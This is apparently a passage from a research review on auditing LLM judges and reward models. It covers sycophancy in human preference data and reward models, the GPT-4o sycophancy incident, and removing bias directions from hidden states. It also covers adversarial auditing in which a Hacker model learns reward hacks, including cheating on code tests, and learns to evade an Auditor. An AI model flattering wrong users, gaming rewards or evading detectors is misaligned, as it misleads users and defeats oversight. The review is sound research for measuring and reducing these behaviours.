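The seven-judge paper's conclusion includes the claim that earlier work on judges had, to its authors' knowledge, not measured sensitivity at all. That is wrong. Besides Hu and colleagues, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, had already measured both rates. They collected 1,884 answers with deliberate errors and 516 with changes that should not affect the score, and people checked the errors by hand. Converting their results for GPT-4-Turbo into $S$ and $R$ gives:

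| Prompt | S | R, long-form writing | R, facts | R, instructions | R, reasoning | R, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain, then score | .71 | .43 | .46 | .43 | .75 | .52 |
| The same with a rubric | .96 | .15 | .27 | .20 | .67 | .33 |

With a rubric, GPT-4-Turbo's overall scores of .96 and .33 are almost identical to the seven judges' average two years later. The rubric made the judge steadier but less sensitive, the trade-off that matched invariance controls for. An auditor who measured only $S$ would have concluded that the rubric was a clear improvement. Part of the effect may come from the rubric prompt's three-point scale, which can hide small losses of quality. A five-point scale helped slightly.

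Two other papers preceded the experiment. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, rewrote responses so that the correct label reversed, and made other changes that should not matter. On average, four judges gave the new label to 63% of reversed responses on one safety benchmark and 50% on another, but each test used only about ten samples. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, edited the safety policy instead of the response. Switching from a strict to a lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction.

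The August experiment adds the comparison at matched invariance and uses annotators who didn't know which version was the edit. Doddapaneni and colleagues' annotators knew, and GPT-4-Turbo had written the original answers and most of the errors it then judged.

### From scientific claims to helpfulness

DeepSeek V4 Flash changed its verdict after only 24.5% of the substantive edits to scientific claims. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) used *MAWILE*, a tool for auditing judges, to test how the same model graded MT-Bench conversations from 1 to 10 for general quality. The model lowered its grade for 65% to 69% of deliberately worsened responses and changed its grade after about 12% of edits that should not matter.

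Those figures look much better, but the comparison favours MT-Bench. Any fall in the grade counted as detecting the damage, while a cosmetic edit counted as a failure only if the grade moved by more than one point. A random half-point drop would therefore raise $R$ without lowering $S$. The damage was also often more obvious than a missing "may". For example, some edits added to the user's request a requirement that the response did not meet.

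Sensitivity also depended heavily on the kind of damage. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught many of the unmet requirements but none of the formatting violations. Using a different model to write the edits changed detection rates by an average of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the cosmetic tests. On grade-school math problems, DeepSeek judged the original answers with about 98% accuracy but missed between a third and a half of the damaged answers. So we can't infer how sensitive a judge is to helpfulness from a low $R$ on scientific claims or from high accuracy on a benchmark.

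Cosmetic edits are also harder to separate from substantive ones when testing helpfulness. Annotators disagreed about whether adding detail to a scientific claim changed it, and in a helpful answer the added detail may be what the user needs. Hassell and colleagues' software left length changes out of the cosmetic tests when it planned the MT-Bench audit, because the rubric rewarded depth.

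## Does the reward follow correctness or agreement with the user?

Ordinary benchmarks can hide an evaluator's preference for agreement, because a correct response agrees with the user whenever the user is right.

Suppose every prompt in a benchmark includes the user's guess, and 80% of the guesses are right. The evaluator chooses between a correct and an incorrect response, exactly one of which agrees with the user. If it ignores correctness and always chooses the response that agrees, it will be 80% accurate.

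| Evaluator | User right | User wrong | Overall | Same questions, no guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only agreement | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Ignores the user, recognises 80% of correct answers | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The evaluator that rewards only agreement looks like the best of the three when the user is right, and its fault appears only when the user is wrong. But a low score in that case could mean that an evaluator can't identify the correct answer, so the auditor also needs its accuracy on the same questions when the user offers no guess. For each question, the auditor can use the same pair of responses in all three conditions and change only the user's message.

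*One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how often reward models that had favoured the correct answer switched to a wrong one when the user suggested it. On multiple-choice grade-school math, the rate was 86.9% for a small model built on DeBERTa and 25.2% for Skywork-Qwen-8B. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because another 8-billion-parameter model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, switched 75.6% of the time.

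### What human preferences rewarded in 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of sycophancy in human preferences. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of human choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

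No feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was sometimes more predictive. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

The regression controls for truthfulness only as GPT-4 judged it. If GPT-4 missed some errors and users were usually right, agreement with the user would still be evidence of truth after controlling for GPT-4's label. Some of the weight on agreement could therefore come from annotators who cared only about truth.

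The team also wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles too much causes arthritis. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

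The 95% overstates the preference for agreement because people wrote the brief corrections without supporting detail, while each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts according to a related reward model. The 45% is a fairer comparison, but the researchers ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. On the hardest ones, the reward model may have made the same mistake as the user. Scoring the same answers to a neutral question would have helped to separate that mistake from a preference for agreement.

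### Splitting preferences by whether the user was right

Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, made the distinction that the 80% example calls for. They had a language model label the claims users made in three preference datasets and score how far each response agreed. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

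| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The two moral rows are the most useful comparison because the subject stays roughly the same. When the claim is invalid, the preference for agreement mostly disappears in HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, but not in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators don't generally prefer flattery, and that the effect depends on the claims, the users and the instructions to annotators. But they point out that a reward model can learn to associate agreement with reward from a dataset full of valid claims. They didn't train reward models on the three datasets to test this.

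Even without human preference data, a judge's instructions can make the reward favour agreement over correctness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each of 20 values, they trained a small Llama model once with a rubric that emphasised the value and once with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. On average, the models agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts when the rubric emphasised the value and 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite, compared with 37.9% with a neutral judge. Emphasising the value led to more inappropriate agreement than emphasising its opposite for all 20 values, but the team had selected these values because they seemed likely to produce sycophancy. Twenty randomly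 chosen values had effects in both directions.

Explicit instructions against sycophancy may not stop a reward model from rewarding it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model fitted to a language model's preferences gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the written principles guiding those preferences discouraged it.

### Sixty-four answers on each side

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on questions where the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's previous one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user's stance and 64 when instructed to put factual accuracy first. The reward models then scored all the responses. On about 30% to 40% of the prompts, the responses written to support the user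 had the higher average score.

Correction received higher rewards than agreement on most prompts, so the result isn't evidence of a general preference for agreement. A reward model that often failed to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones could produce similar figures even if its scores didn't depend on the user. The instructions may also have changed the style of the responses. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the agreeing responses may sound more encouraging, and that the study did not control for length or sentiment.

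On 22% of the prompts listed in the paper, the user suggests the *correct* answer. Both instructions then call for agreement, so either set might score higher by chance. If a figure of 35% included these prompts, and half of them favoured the "agreeing" set, the figure for the remaining prompts would be about 31%.

### How optimisation turns a tilt into behaviour

The more general contribution of the paper is its explanation of what happens when developers train a model against such a reward. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Let $p$ be the probability that the model agrees with a mistaken user before training, and $p_\beta$ the probability afterwards. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages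 of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing and correcting responses. It follows that

$$\frac{p_\beta}{1-p_\beta} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

Suppose the model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, and agreement always earns one point more than correction. Training then raises agreement to 40% at $\beta = 1$ and 65% at $\beta = 2$. A model that never agrees with mistaken users would not start doing so, because training multiplies the existing probability of agreement, which is zero.

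When optimisation is weak, the change is approximately

$$p_\beta - p \approx \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,r) = \beta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta,$$

where $A$ is 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, and $\Delta$ is the average reward for agreement minus the average reward for correction. A positive gap therefore increases sycophancy.

Strong optimisation can reverse this, because the outcome then depends more on the highest-scoring responses. Suppose that agreement still earns 1 point every time, but 5% of corrections are outstanding and earn 5 points, while the rest earn 0. Corrections then average only .25 points. At $\beta = .5$, agreement rises slightly, from 20% to 21%, but at $\beta = 1$ it falls to 8%. This could help explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects. Two kinds of sycophancy decreased when they used Claude 2's reward model to select the best of up to 32 responses, but some kinds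 increased during reinforcement learning.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap to annotators. With unlimited data that fit the Bradley-Terry model, $\Delta$ equals the average log-odds that annotators choose an agreeing response over a correcting one. This average can favour one kind of response even when annotators choose the other more often. If 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds are .9 × .41 − .1 × 4.60 = −.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. The margins Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured therefore don't determine what a reward model will learn.

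To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by the sign of the reward gap. They then had a separate model answer without instructions to agree or correct, and selected the highest-scoring of $N$ responses. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had earned more reward and fell on the others. They used the same reward model to measure the gap and select the responses, so some relationship between the gap and the change in sycophancy was likely. But the result makes it less plausible that the gap came only from the styles the two instructions produced.

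One proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreement, just large enough to keep sycophancy from increasing. If agreement always earns one extra point, the penalty is one point. The penalty applies only where the user is wrong, so a developer must be able to detect false beliefs as well as agreement. Penalising all agreement would also lower the reward for correct answers whenever the user is right.

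### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." This was an early assessment, and the account includes no experiment that removes one change at a time.

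Thumbs ratings come from the person whose belief the response may confirm or contradict. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the responses, because someone with a misconception may favour the answer that confirms it. Chatbot Arena's voters are also real users, which may be why their preference for agreement persisted on invalid moral claims. Neither case tests the conjecture directly, because much else differed too.

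The offline evaluations generally looked good, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Those A/B tests included thumbs ratings, so they partly repeated the measurement that training had just optimised. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, agreement between two such similar methods is closer to reliability than to validity. None of the tests required for release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results.

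OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, and then restored the previous version of the model. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to refine its training techniques. In the later account, it commits to adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and giving more weight to hands-on testing. It also plans an optional early testing phase and better offline and A/B tests.

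### Is sycophancy one construct?

An evaluation for "sycophancy" would have to cover flattery, emotional validation and agreement with false claims. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether chat models represent such behaviours separately. They used arithmetic problems and simple facts that the models demonstrably knew, and varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the response included praise. They counted repeating a false claim as sycophantic agreement and repeating a true one as genuine agreement.

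For each behaviour, the team averaged the model's internal activity over responses that showed it and subtracted the average over those that didn't, which gave a direction in the model's activity space. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about .99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about .07, though it rose somewhat in later layers. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below .2 in every layer.

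The researchers then added or subtracted each direction while the model was answering. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points:

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
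| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is good evidence that one general tendency to please doesn't control all three behaviours. It is less clear what separates the two kinds of agreement, because sycophantic agreement is always false in these data and genuine agreement is always true. The directions may therefore partly reflect whether the model is stating a falsehood. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open the relationship to honesty and deception.

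Behaviours can also have separate directions and still occur together. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello et al., 2026) had people rate chatbots in conversations about moral and personal questions. The ratings formed three factors: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. These correlated at .27 to .62, and the paper treats them as parts of one broader construct. However, the researchers had instructed the chatbots either to be both agreeable and flattering or to challenge the user, which would raise the correlation between agreement and flattery whether or not the two normally occur together.

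Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted a model to agree out of warmth, a desire for approval or fear of conflict. The three modes were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity, but they also shared a dominant direction.

All of this is about chat models or people's impressions of them, and reward models may be different. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a finding by Beigi and colleagues that exploiting a reward model through sycophancy involves nearly the same region of its internal representation as exploiting it through length. A model optimised for only one of these also did more of the other. If that holds generally, a reward model may not separate sycophancy from length, let alone one kind of sycophancy from another.

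### Praise for moral and factual answers

Praise is a problem only when it exceeds what the user has earned. A child who solves an easy sum may deserve enthusiasm that would be excessive for an engineer. A follow-up paper, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), therefore uses a contribution's quality and the user's expected ability to estimate how much praise the contribution deserves, then subtracts that estimate from the praise the model gave.

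By this metric, GPT-5.4 praised users excessively in 53.9% of responses to moral reasoning. The table compares the metric with human annotations for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and adds the human annotations for GPT-5.4:

| Responses with excessive praise | Moral reasoning | Economics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, metric | 41.9% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, human annotators | 29.6% | 3.8% | 5.7% |
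| GPT-5.4, human annotators | 49.6% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The metric seems to exaggerate the contrast for Claude, but the contrast is also large in the human annotations. An audit limited to questions with checkable answers would find almost no excessive praise in either model.

A general-purpose judge is also weak at detecting excessive responses. When GPT-5.4 saw the whole conversation, it correctly ranked an excessive response as more excessive than an acceptable one 70.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The metric scored 91.9%, although the researchers had fitted it to their own annotations. The metric scored 84.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 69.9% when tested against the judgments of two experienced teachers who had no part in developing the metric.

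An evaluator that passes a test with false arithmetic claims could still reward flattery of a weak moral argument. Sycophancy may be one broad construct, but the highest correlation that Rehani and colleagues found between two of its facets was .62, which means those two share only 38% of their variance. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures three behaviours separately: abandoning a correct answer under pushback, mirroring the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image. Reward models need separate tests too, and so do attempts to remove sycophancy from their internal activity. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering rewrites slightly less often than people did, but this doesn't show whether the same models would correct a user who was wrong.

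## Looking inside: can a bias be removed without touching the rest?

If a reward model's final hidden state represents quality and a confound along different directions, an auditor can delete the confound's direction and leave judgments of quality intact. If the two share a direction, deleting it will damage both. Daniel Fein, Max Lamparth and colleagues tested such deletions on five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. They worked well for length and expressions of doubt, unevenly for position in a list, and inconsistently for agreement with the user.

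### Finding a direction and deleting it

Fein and colleagues collect final-layer hidden states for two sets of texts, such as verbose and concise correct answers to the same questions. The probe $p$ is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

$$p = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}.$$

They then subtract the part of each hidden state $h$ that lies along the probe:

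$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction completely, and setting $\alpha = 0.5$ removes half of it. To delete several biases at once, the method first makes the probes perpendicular to one another.

In most reward models the last layer is linear, so the reward is $r = w^\top h + b$. Substituting the edited hidden state gives

$$r_{\text{null}} = r - \alpha\,(w^\top p)(p^\top h).$$

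The deletion therefore subtracts a multiple of the probe's reading from the reward. The multiplier $w^\top p$ measures how much the reward depends on the probe's direction. If it is zero, the deletion changes no scores, even if the probe detects the property well.

Suppose a hidden state has only two dimensions, quality and length, and the reward gives them weights of 1 and .5. The table shows the weights after deleting two different probes (invented numbers):

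| Probe (quality, length) | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 1 | .5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (.6, .8) | .4 | −.3 |

The slanted probe in the last row captures some quality along with length. Deleting it removes more than half of the weight on quality and turns the preference for long answers into a penalty.

Slanted probes are hard to avoid. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a trained classifier can use features correlated with a concept even when the concept's own features would give 100% accuracy, because the extra features let it separate the groups by a wider margin. A difference of averages can also be slanted, because it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. Matched pairs help by limiting those differences. For the doubt probe, the two texts in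 each pair differ only in whether the answer begins with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". For the length probe, a language model rewrote each answer to be longer, so the direction also includes any other change the rewriting made.

### Length, doubt and position

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues paired an incorrect answer to a grade-school math question with a correct one of similar length (about 170 words on average) or with a verbose rewrite of the correct one (about 480 words). The table shows how often each reward model chose the correct answer:

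| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The older DeBERTa model rewarded length, and its accuracy on these questions apparently depended entirely on that, because it did no better than guessing once the direction was deleted. The four newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, penalised length. Deleting the direction closed most of the gap for three of them but had no significant effect on the fourth, Skywork-Llama-8B.

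Across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the deletion raised the correlation between AllenAI-Llama-8B's rewards and response length from .37 to .44, because it removed a penalty on long answers. An auditor who looked only at this correlation could have concluded that the deletion made things worse. Correlations among responses to the *same* prompt are more relevant to best-of-N sampling. With 64 answers to each math question, the average size of these correlations across the five models fell from .076 to .007. The accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

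Adding an expression of doubt to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points (the paper's text has "22.6%", but its table gives points). After the deletion, the remaining effect ranged from a 1.8-point penalty to a 3.6-point advantage.

The deletion also uncovered a useful link between Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for confidence and its ability to identify correct answers. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the model originally preferred the plain version of a correct answer to the hedged one about 99% of the time, whether or not it could identify that answer as correct. After the deletion, it preferred the plain version 65.4% of the time when it could and 33.7% when it couldn't.

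Position bias was harder to remove. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions should not depend on whether the correct option is A, B, C or D. On math questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

### What else the deletion changed

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when the researchers removed several biases together. They call the edited models non-inferior, but their test used a margin of five percentage points, so it could not rule out smaller losses. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points when they removed only its length bias.

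Accuracy also depends only on which response scores highest. Deleting the doubt direction reduced one Skywork model's average reward gap between good and bad responses from 20.2 to 5.2, but no Skywork model's accuracy fell by more than 0.1 points. With a linear last layer, the formula above implies that the deleted direction carried about three quarters of the gap. Fein and colleagues interpret such reductions as the removal of spurious correlations, but hedging alone is unlikely to account for so much of the difference between good and bad responses. The direction probably also contained other information about quality, which the remaining directions largely duplicated.

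In another experiment, removing a bias clearly worsened one model's calibration. The researchers appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and checked whether a reward model favoured higher confidence on questions it could answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, deleting the confidence directions raised the correlation between favouring higher confidence and being able to answer from .18 to .39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which was better calibrated to begin with, the same deletion lowered it from .35 to .13, while deleting only half left it at .35.

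### Caving to a wrong user, learning from a right one

For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues built the probe from answers that agreed or disagreed with a user's suggestion, then measured two rates. The cave rate is how often a wrong suggestion made the reward model drop a correct answer. The help rate is how often a correct suggestion led it to the right answer on questions it had answered incorrectly without a suggestion. The table shows five of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. BigBench is a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

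| Reward model and dataset | Cave rate, before | After | Help rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5% | 16.0% | 57.0% | 16.8% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, BigBench | 30.5% | 17.7% | 35.9% | 16.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% | 36.2% | 82.6% | 37.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, math | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |
| DeBERTa, MMLU | 55.3% | 56.9% | 27.8% | 29.4% |

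The cave rate fell significantly in 12 of the 20 combinations, but the help rate fell significantly in 17. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user shares a direction with useful signals, and classify sycophancy as a bias that resists linear correction.

The falling help rate is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A reward model that ignored suggestions entirely would give the same answers with or without them, so its cave and help rates would both be zero. In the first two rows, the deletion lowered both rates, as successfully removing agreement should. Whether the lower help rate counts as damage depends on whether an evaluator should treat a user's suggestion as evidence. On math, the deletion made AllenAI-Llama-8B cave more often, which is a much clearer failure.

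Some of DeBERTa's caving probably comes from instability when the prompt changes rather than from deference. On questions it answered correctly without a suggestion, it chose the right answer only 60.2% of the time when the user suggested that answer. AllenAI-Llama-8B kept the right answer 99.6% of the time in the same test, so deference explains nearly all of its caving.

A linear correction had already reduced a different kind of sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on a reward model's activations and subtracted its score $s$ from the reward:

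$$\hat r = r - \lambda s.$$

This correction has the same form as Fein and colleagues' deletion, except that the researchers choose the multiplier $\lambda$. They asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems and had the reward model select the best of up to 32 responses. Stronger selection made the feedback depend more on whether the user had said they liked the poem when the original reward was used, and less when the corrected reward was used. Here there is no reason for the evaluator to follow the user, because liking a poem doesn't make it better, so the correction had no help rate to lower.

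### What a classifier can and cannot detect

As further evidence, Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of hidden states, deleted the direction it used, and trained another. The table gives the range across the five reward models. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so .5 is chance.

| Groups to separate | AUC, first classifier | AUC after one deletion |
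|---|---|---|
| Verbose and concise | .84–1.00 | .51–.77 |
| Hedged and plain | .81–1.00 | .52–.56 |
| Positions | .64–.94 | .51–.54 |
| Agreement with a wrong and a right user | .49–.77 | .38–.53 |
| Writing styles of different models | .66–.85 | .53–.62 |

The sycophancy classifier had a harder task than the others because it had to detect whether the user was right, not just whether the response agreed. Its low AUC could mean that the hidden states hardly distinguish the two cases, but the probe may instead have missed information that the reward model uses. The reward layer is itself a linear readout of those states, and in the length test Skywork-Qwen-8B's reward layer chose the correct concise answer 84.9% of the time. That test compares answers to the same question, whereas the AUC also compares answers to different questions, whose hidden states differ for many other reasons.

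Style also differs less from the "simple" biases than the classification implies, since its AUC fell about as close to chance as position's did. Fein and colleagues do not report how rewards change after deleting a style direction. Their main evidence of style bias is that rewards correlate with how closely a response resembles a particular language model's writing. The correlations average only about .1 in absolute value, and the highest, .37, is for resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All five reward models tended to score responses higher the more they resembled Qwen's, possibly because Qwen writes better answers than the other models in the comparison.

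A successful probe shows that a network holds some information, but not that the network uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe in the chat model Gemma-2-9B when the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the model's activity into 16,384 features. Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were among the 100 that most affected the model's choice of "True" or "False". Deleting 16 features that were high on both lists changed 13% of answers. Deleting 16 that were high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and deleting 16 random features changed 1%. An auditor who finds a sycophancy direction in a reward model's middle layers must still edit it and see whether the rewards change.

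### Two kinds of answer with the same score

Deleting a direction requires someone to name the bias in advance, a limitation that *BiasReducer* (2026) points out. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model, the Hacker, to find responses that a fixed reward model overrates. A second network, the Auditor, learns to distinguish these exploits from human-preferred responses in the original dataset, using only the reward model's hidden state. The Hacker also gets a higher reward when it evades the Auditor's detection.

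The team then took 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with rewards above .85. The average rewards were .91 and .89, which are close because the researchers selected responses with similar scores. The Auditor's average estimates of the probability that a response was genuine differed by more than .6. This result is more interesting, but it may partly reflect who wrote the responses, since the genuine ones came from a dataset and the exploitative ones from trained models. Ordinary responses from the same language model before it learned to exploit the reward would make a better comparison. The Auditor is also a nonlinear network with 25 to 50 million parameters, so its success doesn't imply that a single linear projection could remove the exploit.

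Beigi and colleagues' evidence that sycophantic and verbose exploits share a region of the reward model's internal space is a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that preserves local neighbourhoods better than overall distances. Detection results provide firmer support:

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy, AUC | Length, AUC | Cheating on code tests, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | .82 | .77 | .58 |
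| Length | .75 | .79 | .55 |
| Cheating on code tests | .62 | .59 | .84 |

So a detector trained on either sycophancy or length works almost as well on the other. This could be because both exploit the same weakness, or because both datasets contain ordinary prose while the third contains programs. The Hacker's behaviour does not follow this pattern closely. Training it to exploit length raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to only 41.8%, while training it to cheat on code tests raised the rate to 58.7%.

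The Auditor is nevertheless useful in training. The team multiplied each reward by the Auditor's estimate raised to a power, which shrinks the reward for suspected exploits. Sycophancy after reinforcement learning fell from 72.4% to under 40%, with no loss of helpfulness.

### Separable in a chat model, shared in a reward model

These results seem to conflict with Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that chat models have separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. When they deleted the directions for one behaviour at a time, a probe could no longer detect that behaviour in later layers but could still detect the other two.

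Both sets of results can be true, partly because they concern different layers. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' main model, the two kinds of agreement were almost perfectly distinguishable in the middle layers (AUC above .97), but their directions partly realigned in later layers. Fein and colleagues examined only the final layer. Other biases may be easier to isolate in earlier layers too. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports signals of several reward-model biases mainly in early layers, and *SteerRM* (2026) reports the same for formatting.

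Preference training may also discard distinctions that a chat model needs for choosing its next word, because a reward model only has to produce a number that predicts annotators' choices. If annotators rewarded agreement with true and false claims alike, the training loss did nothing to keep the two distinct in the network.

Beigi and colleagues' map also compares sycophancy with length, not different kinds of sycophancy with each other. Two groups of responses that overlap on a flat map may still be separable along one of the thousands of dimensions it leaves out.

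A direct test would repeat Vennemeyer and colleagues' analysis at every layer of Skywork-Qwen-8B and of Qwen3-8B, the chat model it was trained from. If the reward model still separates true from false agreement in its middle layers, an edit there might reduce caving without losing the help that correct users provide. If only the chat model separates them, preference training probably removed the distinction, and the developer would need better training data.

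## Penalising length: what happens when a model is trained on the corrected score

Developers often correct a reward model for one bias and then check the correction on a fixed set of responses, the audit data. A model trained on the corrected score will write different responses, and the correction may not work as well on those. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Max Lamparth, Daniel Fein and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more overconfident and got fewer open-ended questions right. They call this reward bias substitution because the model learns to exploit another bias once the first no longer raises its score.

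Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, scored 4,000 model outputs with an ordinary reward model and found that score correlated strongly with length. Developers have since published many ways to remove this correlation.

### Three strengths of penalty

Lamparth and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters. The reward came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. For each prompt, the chat model wrote four answers, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Before this comparison, the researchers subtracted a penalty from each score:

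$$\tilde r = r - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

At $\lambda = 8$, an answer loses eight points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The team did 12 training runs of 600 steps each, using four random seeds for each of three penalties (0, 4 and 8).

They then tested the models on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which has open-ended factual questions. On TriviaQA, the models also stated the probability that each answer was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the answers with reference answers. In a sycophancy test, a user challenged the models' answers.

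| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
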